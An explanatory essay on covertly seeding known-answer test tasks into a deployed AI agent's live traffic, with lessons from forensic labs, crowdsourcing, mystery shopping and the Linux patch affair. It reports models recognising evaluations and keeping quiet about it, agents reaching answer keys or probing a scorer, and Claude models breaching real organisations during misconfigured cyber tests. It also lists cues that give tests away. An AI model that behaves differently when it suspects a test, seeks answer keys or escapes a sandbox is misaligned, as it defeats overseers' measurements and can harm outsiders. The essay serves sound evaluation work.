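The organisation behind the agent can also recognise a test, even if the model doesn't. A shop that knows which accounts belong to a regulator could serve those accounts with a better model or have staff check their refunds, and no one could tell from the conversation. A test can also get special treatment without deliberate cheating. For example, an engineer who finds a failed request in the logs may repair that one order without fixing the fault that caused it.

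More natural wording doesn't help against this. A deployer can limit the list of test accounts to a few people who don't work on the agent, and check whether the same model version and servers handled the seeded and organic requests. An outsider can't see those records, but can spread the tests over several people's accounts and ask ordinary customers to share some of their conversations for comparison.

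### Blind samples in a crime laboratory

Forensic laboratories have the same problem with human analysts, who take regular proficiency tests but know that they are being tested. In 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center began giving its analysts blind samples as well. Its quality division prepares a sample with a known result and submits it as if it came from a real case.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the laboratory first studied how each section receives evidence, so that the blind cases would look ordinary. The laboratory submitted 973 blind samples from 2015 to 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests, about 5% of those submitted.

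The 51 reported cases of recognition may be an undercount, because an analyst can recognise a sample and not say so. But the analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, so excluding those 51 raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate only from 0.33% to 0.35%.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that the center submitted 317 blind blood samples in just under three years. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol and 228 had one of five target concentrations, so each concentration came up about 46 times on average. Real drivers' results are spread over a continuous range, so an analyst who kept seeing the same few values might start to suspect that some samples were tests.

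### Known-answer questions in online piecework

Repetition is a greater weakness in online microtasks, where companies pay many people small sums for jobs such as labelling pictures. To check the work, a company mixes in "gold questions" whose answers it already knows. Somebody has to establish each answer, so gold questions are always few, and different workers see the same ones.

Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018), showed that workers who pool information can exploit this limit to identify the gold questions. In a longer paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), they found that randomising the gold questions or generating them by program didn't prevent this. They also found, using data from a popular platform, that workers who knew which questions were gold spent more time on them but didn't neglect the others, and the overall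 quality of their work rose. The company would still overestimate that quality if the extra time made the gold answers better than the rest.

An agent usually starts each conversation afresh, so it can't compare today's request with last week's. However, the same model serves every customer, so training on old conversations could help it recognise repeated tasks, as workers can when they pool information. Notes that the agent keeps between conversations could have the same effect. New variants of each task reduce this risk, but the result for program-generated gold questions suggests that variants of one template may still share a recognisable pattern.

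### Hidden checks in shared computing

Around 2000, some research projects, including a search for signals from extraterrestrial life, split huge calculations among thousands of strangers' computers. The New York Times reported that some participants in that search falsified their results. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposed that the organiser compute the results for a few inputs in advance and secretly include those inputs in each participant's share. A participant who has done the work will return the expected results.

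Someone who does only a fraction x of the work, chosen at random, has a probability x of covering any one check. With n independent checks,

probability of escaping = xⁿ

A participant who does 90% of the work has a 35% chance of escaping detection over 10 checks and a 0.5% chance over 50. A participant who does half the work has about a 0.1% chance over 10 checks.

This holds only if the checks look like the other work. If the participant has a probability d of recognising any one check and always does those he recognises, his probability of escaping rises to (d + (1 − d)x)ⁿ. For someone who does half of the remaining work and has an even chance of recognising each of 10 checks, it is 5.6%, almost 60 times as high as if he recognised none. A participant who recognises every check always escapes, however many there are. Similarly, sending more seeded tasks narrows the margin of error but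 doesn't reduce the bias from recognition.

### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

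Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. About three-quarters of the test transcripts were chats, many of them short benchmark questions, which are probably easier to recognise than a refund request from an ordinary account. Li and colleagues also regard such scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

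A model may mention without being asked that it suspects a test, but it often doesn't mention its suspicions. Anthropic examined this in its system card (a published report on tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that card, reports that researchers looked for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity as well as in its words. They found such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Clear recognition appeared in 7.6% of conversation turns, and in about six out of seven of those turns the model didn't mention it. A tester who searches the agent's messages for the word "test" will therefore miss most cases.

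Most of this evidence concerns tests of conduct, but RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) gives a second-hand account of an experiment that included ordinary work. Anthropic translated Claude's internal activity into text. For 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, the text showed a belief that Claude was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The real conversations weren't all about programming, so the difference may be partly due to subject matter.

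### Does recognition change the results?

An agent can recognise when it is in a safety test. Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, describes scenarios in which the model had the chance to commit blackmail or attempt murder. Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often said it was being tested, so its behaviour didn't show what it would do in a real situation. OpenAI also writes that models' ability to recognise tests has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

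Stronger evidence comes from experiments that suppress or strengthen the internal signals linked to recognition. Li and colleagues cite several in which this changed safety-related behaviour. Editing only what a model writes about being tested seems to matter less. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026), a draft report, cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which inserting or removing such sentences in models' written reasoning had a limited effect on behaviour. The two results are compatible if these sentences result from recognition and removing them leaves the recognition in place.

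None of this shows that recognition raises success on ordinary tasks. In a safety test, a model that suspects it is being watched can refrain from doing something forbidden, but an agent that has misunderstood the returns policy will give the wrong refund whether or not it suspects a test. Recognition is more likely to help an agent avoid careless errors, such as failing to reopen an order after changing it.

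A deployer can measure the effect of recognition on its own agent by sending the same seeded requests in two versions, one of which includes a statement that it is a test. If the statement makes no difference to the failure rate, recognising an unannounced test probably doesn't matter much either, though the result may not hold for the next model. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 6% one takes about 720 runs of each version, or half as many if both versions use the same tasks and the within-task correlation is 0.5.

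### Tests built from real conversations

The best results so far on making tests hard to recognise come from reusing organic tasks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having a new model write another. OpenAI used only conversations from users who allow this, and removed identifying details first.

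When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as evaluations. It gave the same label to almost 100% of traditional tests, including SWE-bench. OpenAI simulated the traffic to predict how often a new model would misbehave, for instance by lying about its use of tools, and the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. This is again mostly evidence about conduct. Nobody had written down the correct outcomes of the conversations, so the method doesn't give a failure rate on ordinary tasks.

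A tester can borrow part of the method by starting from a real customer's request and changing the names and facts until only one outcome is correct. The request keeps the customer's spelling, impatience and odd order of events. But each change can introduce an inconsistency, so OpenAI's 5.1% may not apply to the edited version.

### Measuring how recognisable the tasks are

The tester can check whether seeded tasks are recognisable by mixing seeded and organic requests of the same type, say 100 of each, and asking a judge to separate them. The judge might be an employee who handles such requests every day, the agent's own model, or a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples to tell the two apart). A classifier is the strictest test because it may find regularities that nobody thought to look for. The tester has to evaluate it on requests it wasn't trained on.

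The result is two error rates, the share of seeded requests that the judge takes for real and the share of organic requests that it takes for tests. If the judge is guessing, they add up to about 100%. If it finds 70 of 100 seeded requests and wrongly picks out 20 of 100 organic ones, the error rates are 30% and 20%, and the seeded requests are fairly easy to recognise. Both rates are necessary because a model that suspects 5% of seeded requests isn't recognising anything if it also suspects 5% of organic ones. A judge that sorts half of the 200 requests correctly has done no better than chance, but the margin of error is about ±7 points, so it may still have some ability to tell them apart.

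Seeded requests are much rarer in live traffic than in this mixture. With 20 seeded and 10,000 organic requests a day, the same judge would flag 14 seeded requests and 2,000 organic ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. An agent that changed its behaviour only when nearly certain would treat both kinds alike. But an agent that took extra care at the slightest suspicion would take it on 70% of seeded requests and only 20% of organic ones, so the measured failure rate would be too low.

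Li and colleagues found that such a test can mislead because of how the question is worded or which model wrote the replies. GPT-5.4 almost never labelled the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests when asked about the motive behind the request, but nearly always did when asked where the request came from. The tester should therefore try several questions on a small sample and use the most successful ones on the rest. Every judge also rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than real conversations with other models. If one version of the agent handled the seeded requests and another handled the organic ones, the judge may be distinguishing the versions rather than the requests.

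The judge also needs everything the agent can read, including the account history and the results of its tools. When OpenAI first simulated the work of coding agents, the simulated runs passed for real ones only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, after OpenAI gave the model that imitated the tools a copy of the code from the time, a record of earlier tool results and read-only access to other data. A seeded task mostly avoids the problem of unrealistic tool results because it uses the live tools, except where the tester has blocked a payment or a message.

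### Common giveaways

The questions that worked well for Li and colleagues also suggest what to look for. For four of the six models they examined most closely, the best set of questions included one about whether the conversation had developed naturally, with informal wording and spontaneous follow-ups. Others in their collection ask whether the user already seems to know what a good answer looks like, and whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone. The table adds giveaways likely in a shop.

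| Giveaway | Can the model notice it? | Can the organisation notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gives every relevant fact at once, in tidy sentences | Yes | Only by reading the conversation |
| The request falls exactly on the limit of a rule | Yes | Only by reading the conversation |
| The account has one order and no earlier contact with the shop | If the agent can read the history | Yes |
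| Names, goods or prices look invented | Yes | Yes |
| A blocked tool returns an unusual confirmation | Yes | Yes |
| Many requests share a payment card, address or time of day | Rarely, if each conversation starts afresh | Yes |

Some organic requests have these features too. A new customer may write a perfectly clear message about her only order, and a seeded set without such customers would be unrepresentative. Each feature should be about as common in the seeded requests as in the organic ones.

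### Protecting the answer key

An agent that recognises a seeded task still has to do the work to pass, unless it finds the answer key. It may come across the key during an ordinary search, without any sign that it has recognised a test.

A revision to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the effect on scores. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, Anthropic found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Marking them wrong lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several agents worked together on the benchmark, a check flagged 11 such answers. Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those questions again, and the agents still got eight right. The score changed little because the benchmark is large. In a set of 200 seeded tasks with 12 failures, three more would raise the failure rate from 6% to 7.5%.

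The scoring program also needs protection. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

The tester should keep the answer key and the scoring program on a system the agent cannot read or change, and score a run only after the agent has finished. Order notes, support tickets and shared folders must not mention the expected outcome. Before the first task, the tester can log in with the agent's permissions and search for a distinctive phrase from the key. If a key leaks, the tester must retire the task and check earlier runs for passes in which the agent never looked up the facts it needed.

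## Who has to consent, and who can be harmed?

A seeded task works only if the agent takes it for a real one, and usually some of the people it affects don't know about it either. In the online shop, they may include the employee who takes over an escalated refund, the customers waiting behind it and a courier the agent writes to. Researchers normally ask people before involving them in a study. Testers can often do this too, even though they must hide the task from the agent. Asking people spoils a test only if it changes the behaviour being measured, which in most seeded tasks is the agent's.

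### The shop and its model provider

A shop that tests its own agent consents by ordering the test, but one department can't always consent for another. If a support manager adds test refund requests to live traffic without warning other teams, the fraud team may open an investigation and the finance team may find payments it can't explain. Both teams can know about the tests without affecting the result, as long as neither helps run the agent.

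If the shop rents its model, the provider loses nothing from ordinary tests because the shop pays for every run. But some tests look like abuse, for example when the simulated customer tries to get another customer's address. A provider that sees hundreds of these may block the shop's access, and real customers would then lose the service. The shop can avoid this with a contract that allows such tests without specifying when they will run or from which accounts.

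### Customers in the queue and customers' accounts

If the only employee who handles escalated cases spends ten minutes on a test while 12 customers wait for her, those customers together lose two hours. Tests can also use up things customers want, such as the last coat in a size. *Secret shopper studies*, a guide for researchers who phone clinics posing as patients, advises them to keep the calls short and not to book actual appointments.

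The shop can't ask these customers for consent, because it doesn't know in advance who will be waiting. It can announce on its website that it tests its service with simulated requests, but few customers will read this. The shop can protect them better by capping the number of escalated tests per day and withdrawing a test when the queue for staff is longer than, say, five minutes. By the time the shop withdraws a test, the tester has recorded whether the agent was right to escalate. Withdrawn tests should stay in the results, or the failure rate will leave out the busiest hours.

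Using a real customer's account is riskier, because the agent might change her address, refund the wrong order or leave a fraud warning on her file. The shop should get her full consent, which is easy because she can know everything about the test without spoiling it, as long as nothing in her account mentions it. The shop can pay her for taking part and promise to restore the account afterwards.

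Outside testers often use their own accounts and bank cards. The UK Market Research Society (MRS, 2011) requires its members to warn mystery shoppers that using a personal card may reveal who they are and that applying for a loan may affect their credit rating.

### Employees, and the codes for mystery shopping

Tests that are escalated to employees take up their time and may record their mistakes. Mystery shopping does the same, and its professional codes cover both effects in detail. Both the MRS guidelines and *Mystery Shopping Studies* (2005), from the international market researchers' association ESOMAR, allow covert visits if the employer has notified its staff in advance.

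| Subject | ESOMAR (2005) | MRS (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer must tell staff | That a study will take place within a future period, its aims, and whether it will identify or record them | That mystery shopping may take place, its aims, how the employer will use the results, and any recording |
| Staff who earn commission | The employer says whether it will consider making up lost pay | The researcher considers shorter visits or compensation |
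| Use against individuals | Nobody may use the findings to discipline or disadvantage them | Training and rewards are preferable to discipline, and the employer must announce any link to terms of employment |
| Staff of other firms, who have had no notice | Visits take as little time as possible and cause no substantial disadvantage | No recordings, no names, and only combined results |

MRS's *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023) still allows recordings only when a company tests its own informed staff.

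The two organisations differ most on whether a company may use results against individuals. ESOMAR forbids this, but it lets a company use results in a bonus system if it doesn't call the exercise research. An employee who loses a bonus after a bad visit will probably feel punished. The MRS rules are more permissive but clearer, because an employee at least knows beforehand what could happen to her after a bad visit.

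A third association, MSPA Americas, represents mystery shopping companies and has a separate code for individual shoppers. Its training course *Professional Responsibility & Ethics* reminds shoppers that their reports can affect the lives of a client's employees. However, the association does not arbitrate disputes between its members, according to its *Code of Ethics* page.

These codes bind only association members, so a shop that seeds tasks for its own agent can ignore them, but their rule on advance notice would still suit the shop well. Notice can be very general, as *Medication Recommendation, Counseling, and Pricing for Nasal Sprays in German Community Pharmacies* shows. The researchers wrote to every pharmacy in March 2020 to explain the study and say that visits would take place that year. They gave no dates, did not describe the scenario and offered no way to opt out. An ethics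 committee accepted this because the data were anonymous and nobody recorded the visits.

Pharmacists who receive such a letter may be more careful all year, which would make the results look better than their usual work. This matters less to the shop, because the letter goes to the staff and the test measures the agent. The shop should worry more that an employee who knows about the tests may mistake a real customer with an odd request for a simulated one and give her less attention. The shop can tell staff to treat every case as real, and reveal after each round which cases were tests. Staff can then point out tests that made no sense.

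Seeded failures need stricter rules when the monitor is a person, because the test then measures an individual employee's work. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 seeded failures has a measured recall of 70%, but her true recall could be from 46% to 88%. Disciplining her on this evidence would be unfair even if she had agreed to the test. Results for the whole team are more precise and are enough to correct the monitor's count of failures.

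### A survey of doctors that never took place

In 2011, the US Department of Health and Human Services planned a covert test of medical practices. It published the proposal in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2011), on 28 April and invited comments for 60 days. Callers would pose as new patients and ask for appointments with more than 4,000 primary care doctors in nine states, according to Government Executive's *HHS calls off 'mystery shopper' program to investigate doctors* (2011). The department also wanted to know whether doctors accepted privately insured patients while turning away those in government programmes that paid less (Pear, *U.S. Plans Stealth Survey on Access to Doctors*, 2011).

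A doctor who did this might not admit it in an open survey. After the covert calls, the department planned to contact 11% of the doctors again, tell them about the study, and ask whether they were accepting new patients and how long the wait was (California Healthline, *Obama Administration Planning Covert Survey of Primary Care Doctors*). The follow-up was meant to corroborate the covert calls, but it would also have shown how much doctors' answers changed once they knew who was asking.

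For weeks, only the trade press noticed the plan. California Healthline's *Unsolved Mystery* recounts that the New York Times then put it on the front page on 27 June, and the department shelved it within 48 hours. Doctors called the survey snooping, and others thought it a poor use of tax money. Many doctors also distrusted the government after repeated threats to cut the fees it paid them. The department said that it had reviewed the public comments and that "now is not the time" for the project. *Why HHS abandoned "mystery shopper" study* (Fiegl, 2011) described it as on hold indefinitely.

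Two covert five-minute calls would have taken only ten minutes of a receptionist's time at each practice. The doctors' stronger objection was that the department making the calls also ran programmes that paid many of them. An assurance of confidentiality is harder to believe when it comes from an organisation with that much power over the people it tests, and publishing the plan two months earlier did not change that.

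Rhodes and Miller (2012), in *Simulated Patient Studies*, concluded that such deception is ethically acceptable if researchers protect the subjects' confidentiality, the risks to them are minimal, and the research could add valuable knowledge, according to the summary in *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior*. Rhodes was not neutral, since Penn Medicine's *"Mystery Shopper" Studies* describes her as an expert in studies of this kind, and she had defended them in a medical journal in 2011. But ethics committees have since relied on the analysis. In *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, two committees let researchers send actors to doctors without the doctors' consent, because the risk was minimal and the doctors might have compared notes at their regular association meetings and identified the actors.

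The shop's refund requests meet these conditions fairly easily if staff remain anonymous and the tests take little of their time. The need for deception is less clear. Meyer, a commentator quoted in Relias Media's *"Mystery patient" research*, defends covert studies of doctors, calling the deception "not gratuitous" because doctors who knew the purpose of a visit might behave differently. The shop, however, could have experts review organic runs without deceiving anyone. Its case for seeding therefore rests on lower costs, reliable answer keys and customers' privacy, which justify only small burdens on people who haven't agreed.

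### Flawed patches for Linux

A test of software reviewers caused more lasting damage. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few small patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but would also have introduced security flaws. Wu and Lu called them "hypocrite commits" and wanted to know whether the maintainers would notice the flaws. In effect, they planted faults to test a human monitor, and nobody in the project had agreed to the test.

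The researchers defended themselves in a public statement that December. They said that whenever a maintainer approved a patch, they pointed out the flaw and supplied a correct version, so no flaw from the experiment entered Linux. They argued that they had studied the patch review process, not the behaviour of individuals, and the university's ethics board had decided that the work was not human research. They apologised for wasting the maintainers' time and said they had minimised this by changing fewer than five lines in each patch.

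The precautions against releasing a flaw were sensible, but the distinction between the process and the people is weak, because the process consisted of maintainers reading patches and trusting that the senders meant well.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when another member of the research group sent more faulty patches, which he said came from a new tool for finding bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took them for another experiment and announced a ban on contributions from the whole university. The university suspended the research, and Wu and Lu withdrew their paper from a leading security conference. Kernel developers then re-examined 435 earlier contributions from the university. Most were sound, and 39 needed fixing. A few patches of under five lines had led to weeks of checking, and the ban affected people at the university who had nothing to do with the experiment.

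In an open letter, the researchers admitted that they should have consulted the community. They had not asked permission because they expected that doing so would make the maintainers look out for the patches. They could have asked a few senior maintainers to consent on the project's behalf, keep the secret from the reviewers and stop any flawed patch before release. Companies arrange tests of their own security in much the same way. This would have let someone responsible for the reviewers' time and the safety of Linux decide, though it would not have given each reviewer a choice.

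A shop can test its reviewers more safely, because a seeded failure is only a record of a run, which nobody can install. The risk returns if the shop's systems act on the reviewers' verdicts, for example by paying every refund a reviewer approves.

### Outsiders whom the agent contacts

An agent may also write to people who have no connection with the test. When a simulated customer reports a lost parcel, the agent might contact the courier, a supplier or a neighbour named in the delivery notes. A courier company can agree in its contract to receive occasional test messages, but asking a neighbour for consent would itself be a nuisance, so the tester has to rely on intercepting messages to strangers. If one gets out, the tester should quickly explain what happened and pay for any loss.

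Interception fails when the tester is wrong about what the agent can reach. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

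The organisations bore the consequences of tests they had never agreed to, although these were not seeded tasks and a refund agent has far fewer ways to cause damage. A tester who assumes that the barriers work may not discover for months that they failed. Checking the log of every outgoing message and connection after each run takes little time and gives outsiders a better chance of hearing about a problem in time to limit the damage.

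### Testing a firm without its agreement

An authority that tests the shop from outside may have good reason not to ask for its consent, since the shop could prepare for the test. EU Regulation 2017/2394 on cooperation between national consumer authorities requires each authority to have the power to make test purchases of goods or services, under a cover identity where necessary. Authorities may use this power to detect infringements of the consumer laws that the regulation covers and to gather evidence. An authority could therefore buy a coat and check whether the agent respects a customer's legal right to cancel. The regulation doesn't give it a general power to measure how well the agent follows the shop's own policy.

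EU Regulation 2019/1020, on product safety and market surveillance, lets authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity and take them apart for evidence. The EU's AI Act applies the regulation to the AI systems covered by the Act and lets authorities use this power remotely.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) poses as a customer of the firms it supervises. Its handbook section *SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'* explains that it is very difficult to establish afterwards what a firm told a genuine customer. The FCA can find out the firm's normal practice by recording what the firm tells a mystery shopper. This argument is weaker for an AI agent, because the firm usually has a complete record of every conversation and the FCA may be able to demand it. The FCA would still have to work out the correct answer in each case, whereas with a test purchase it knows the answer in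 advance.

The AI Act also has a consent rule, but it doesn't normally apply to seeded tasks, because it covers temporary tests before a system goes on the market and the agent receiving the tasks is already in use. As adopted in 2024, the rule requires companies that test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions to get informed consent from the people who take part, who may withdraw at any time. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, so the rule would apply to a company that tried out an unreleased hiring agent on real applicants. The shop's refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Data-protection law still applies if the test records what an employee says or does.

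Private testers have no special powers. Anyone may buy a coat and ask for a refund, but a tester who gets money back on false grounds and keeps it may be committing fraud. Private testers should therefore return any refund the shop didn't owe after recording the result.

Terms of service can also restrict this kind of testing. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, have barred access by bots or scripts unless the user has an API key or the company's permission, and OpenAI's have required accurate information from anyone who registers. A tester who sends hundreds of automated requests under invented names could lose the account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the threat of suspension discourages independent research. They want providers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow rules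 on disclosure.

Breaking a website's terms isn't necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictional job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that this would not violate the main US law against computer hacking. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't prevent a company from closing the researchers' accounts or suing them for breach of contract.

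### Customers' privacy

Privacy is the best ethical argument for seeding. An expert who reviews organic runs reads what real people wrote, and customers asking for refunds may disclose personal details, such as that the buyer has died or that a coat no longer fits after an illness. An expert review that costs as much as the first round of seeded tasks would involve reading up to 560 real conversations. The seeded runs contain only the invented customer's story and whatever the shop's staff or systems add.

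The difference is greatest for sensitive services. A deployer whose agent answers medical or legal questions may have promised its users that nobody will read their conversations, and it can keep that promise while testing the agent every day. Privacy rules of this kind slowed Anthropic's investigation of its faults in 2025. A team can also publish its seeded conversations or send them to the model provider for analysis after removing employees' names.

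However, a shop gives up part of this advantage when it uses organic runs to correct the seeded failure rate or to check whether the seeded tasks are recognisable. It can keep these samples small, remove identifying details first and use only conversations from customers who have agreed. But customers who agree may have simpler or less embarrassing problems than those who refuse, so the corrected rate may not hold for all customers. Tracking changes on a fixed set of seeded tasks requires no organic conversations, so it avoids these problems.

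### Honesty towards the model

Some people think that a model might have interests, and that deceiving it needs a justification. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. Anthropic writes that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other aims, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to test for real. It hopes at least to help Claude trust it "when it counts".

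A late refund request fits this example only loosely. It isn't dangerous, and real customers send such requests every day, but the shop can't easily get real requests whose correct outcome it already knows. Anthropic mentions artificial scenarios as one example among others, so the passage doesn't rule out seeded tasks, but it doesn't clearly permit them either.

In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Because Anthropic trains Claude on the document, the document serves as a kind of general notice, like the letter to the German pharmacies. The model can learn that some situations will be artificial without learning which ones. It can't consent in the way a person can, because the company asking for consent also shapes the answer through training.

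Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, takes the opposite view in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She argues that robots are tools that people build and own, and that people should not act as though they had obligations to them. On this view, the shop owes its agent no candour, and a false refund request does not wrong it. There is no agreed test for whether a model has interests, but even if the agent has them, it is hard to see how one more polite conversation about a coat would harm it. Scenarios that threaten a model with deletion or describe cruelty in detail would be harder to defend.

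There is also a practical reason for restraint on either view. Published accounts of tests can end up in training data, and a model that learns that people often lie to it may doubt a true warning or a genuine promise. In *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden proposes that developers commit to honesty in certain circumstances, for example by reserving a special phrase for true statements. They could then keep using fictional scenarios elsewhere. Seeded refund requests would be compatible with such a commitment as long as the tester never used the phrase in one.
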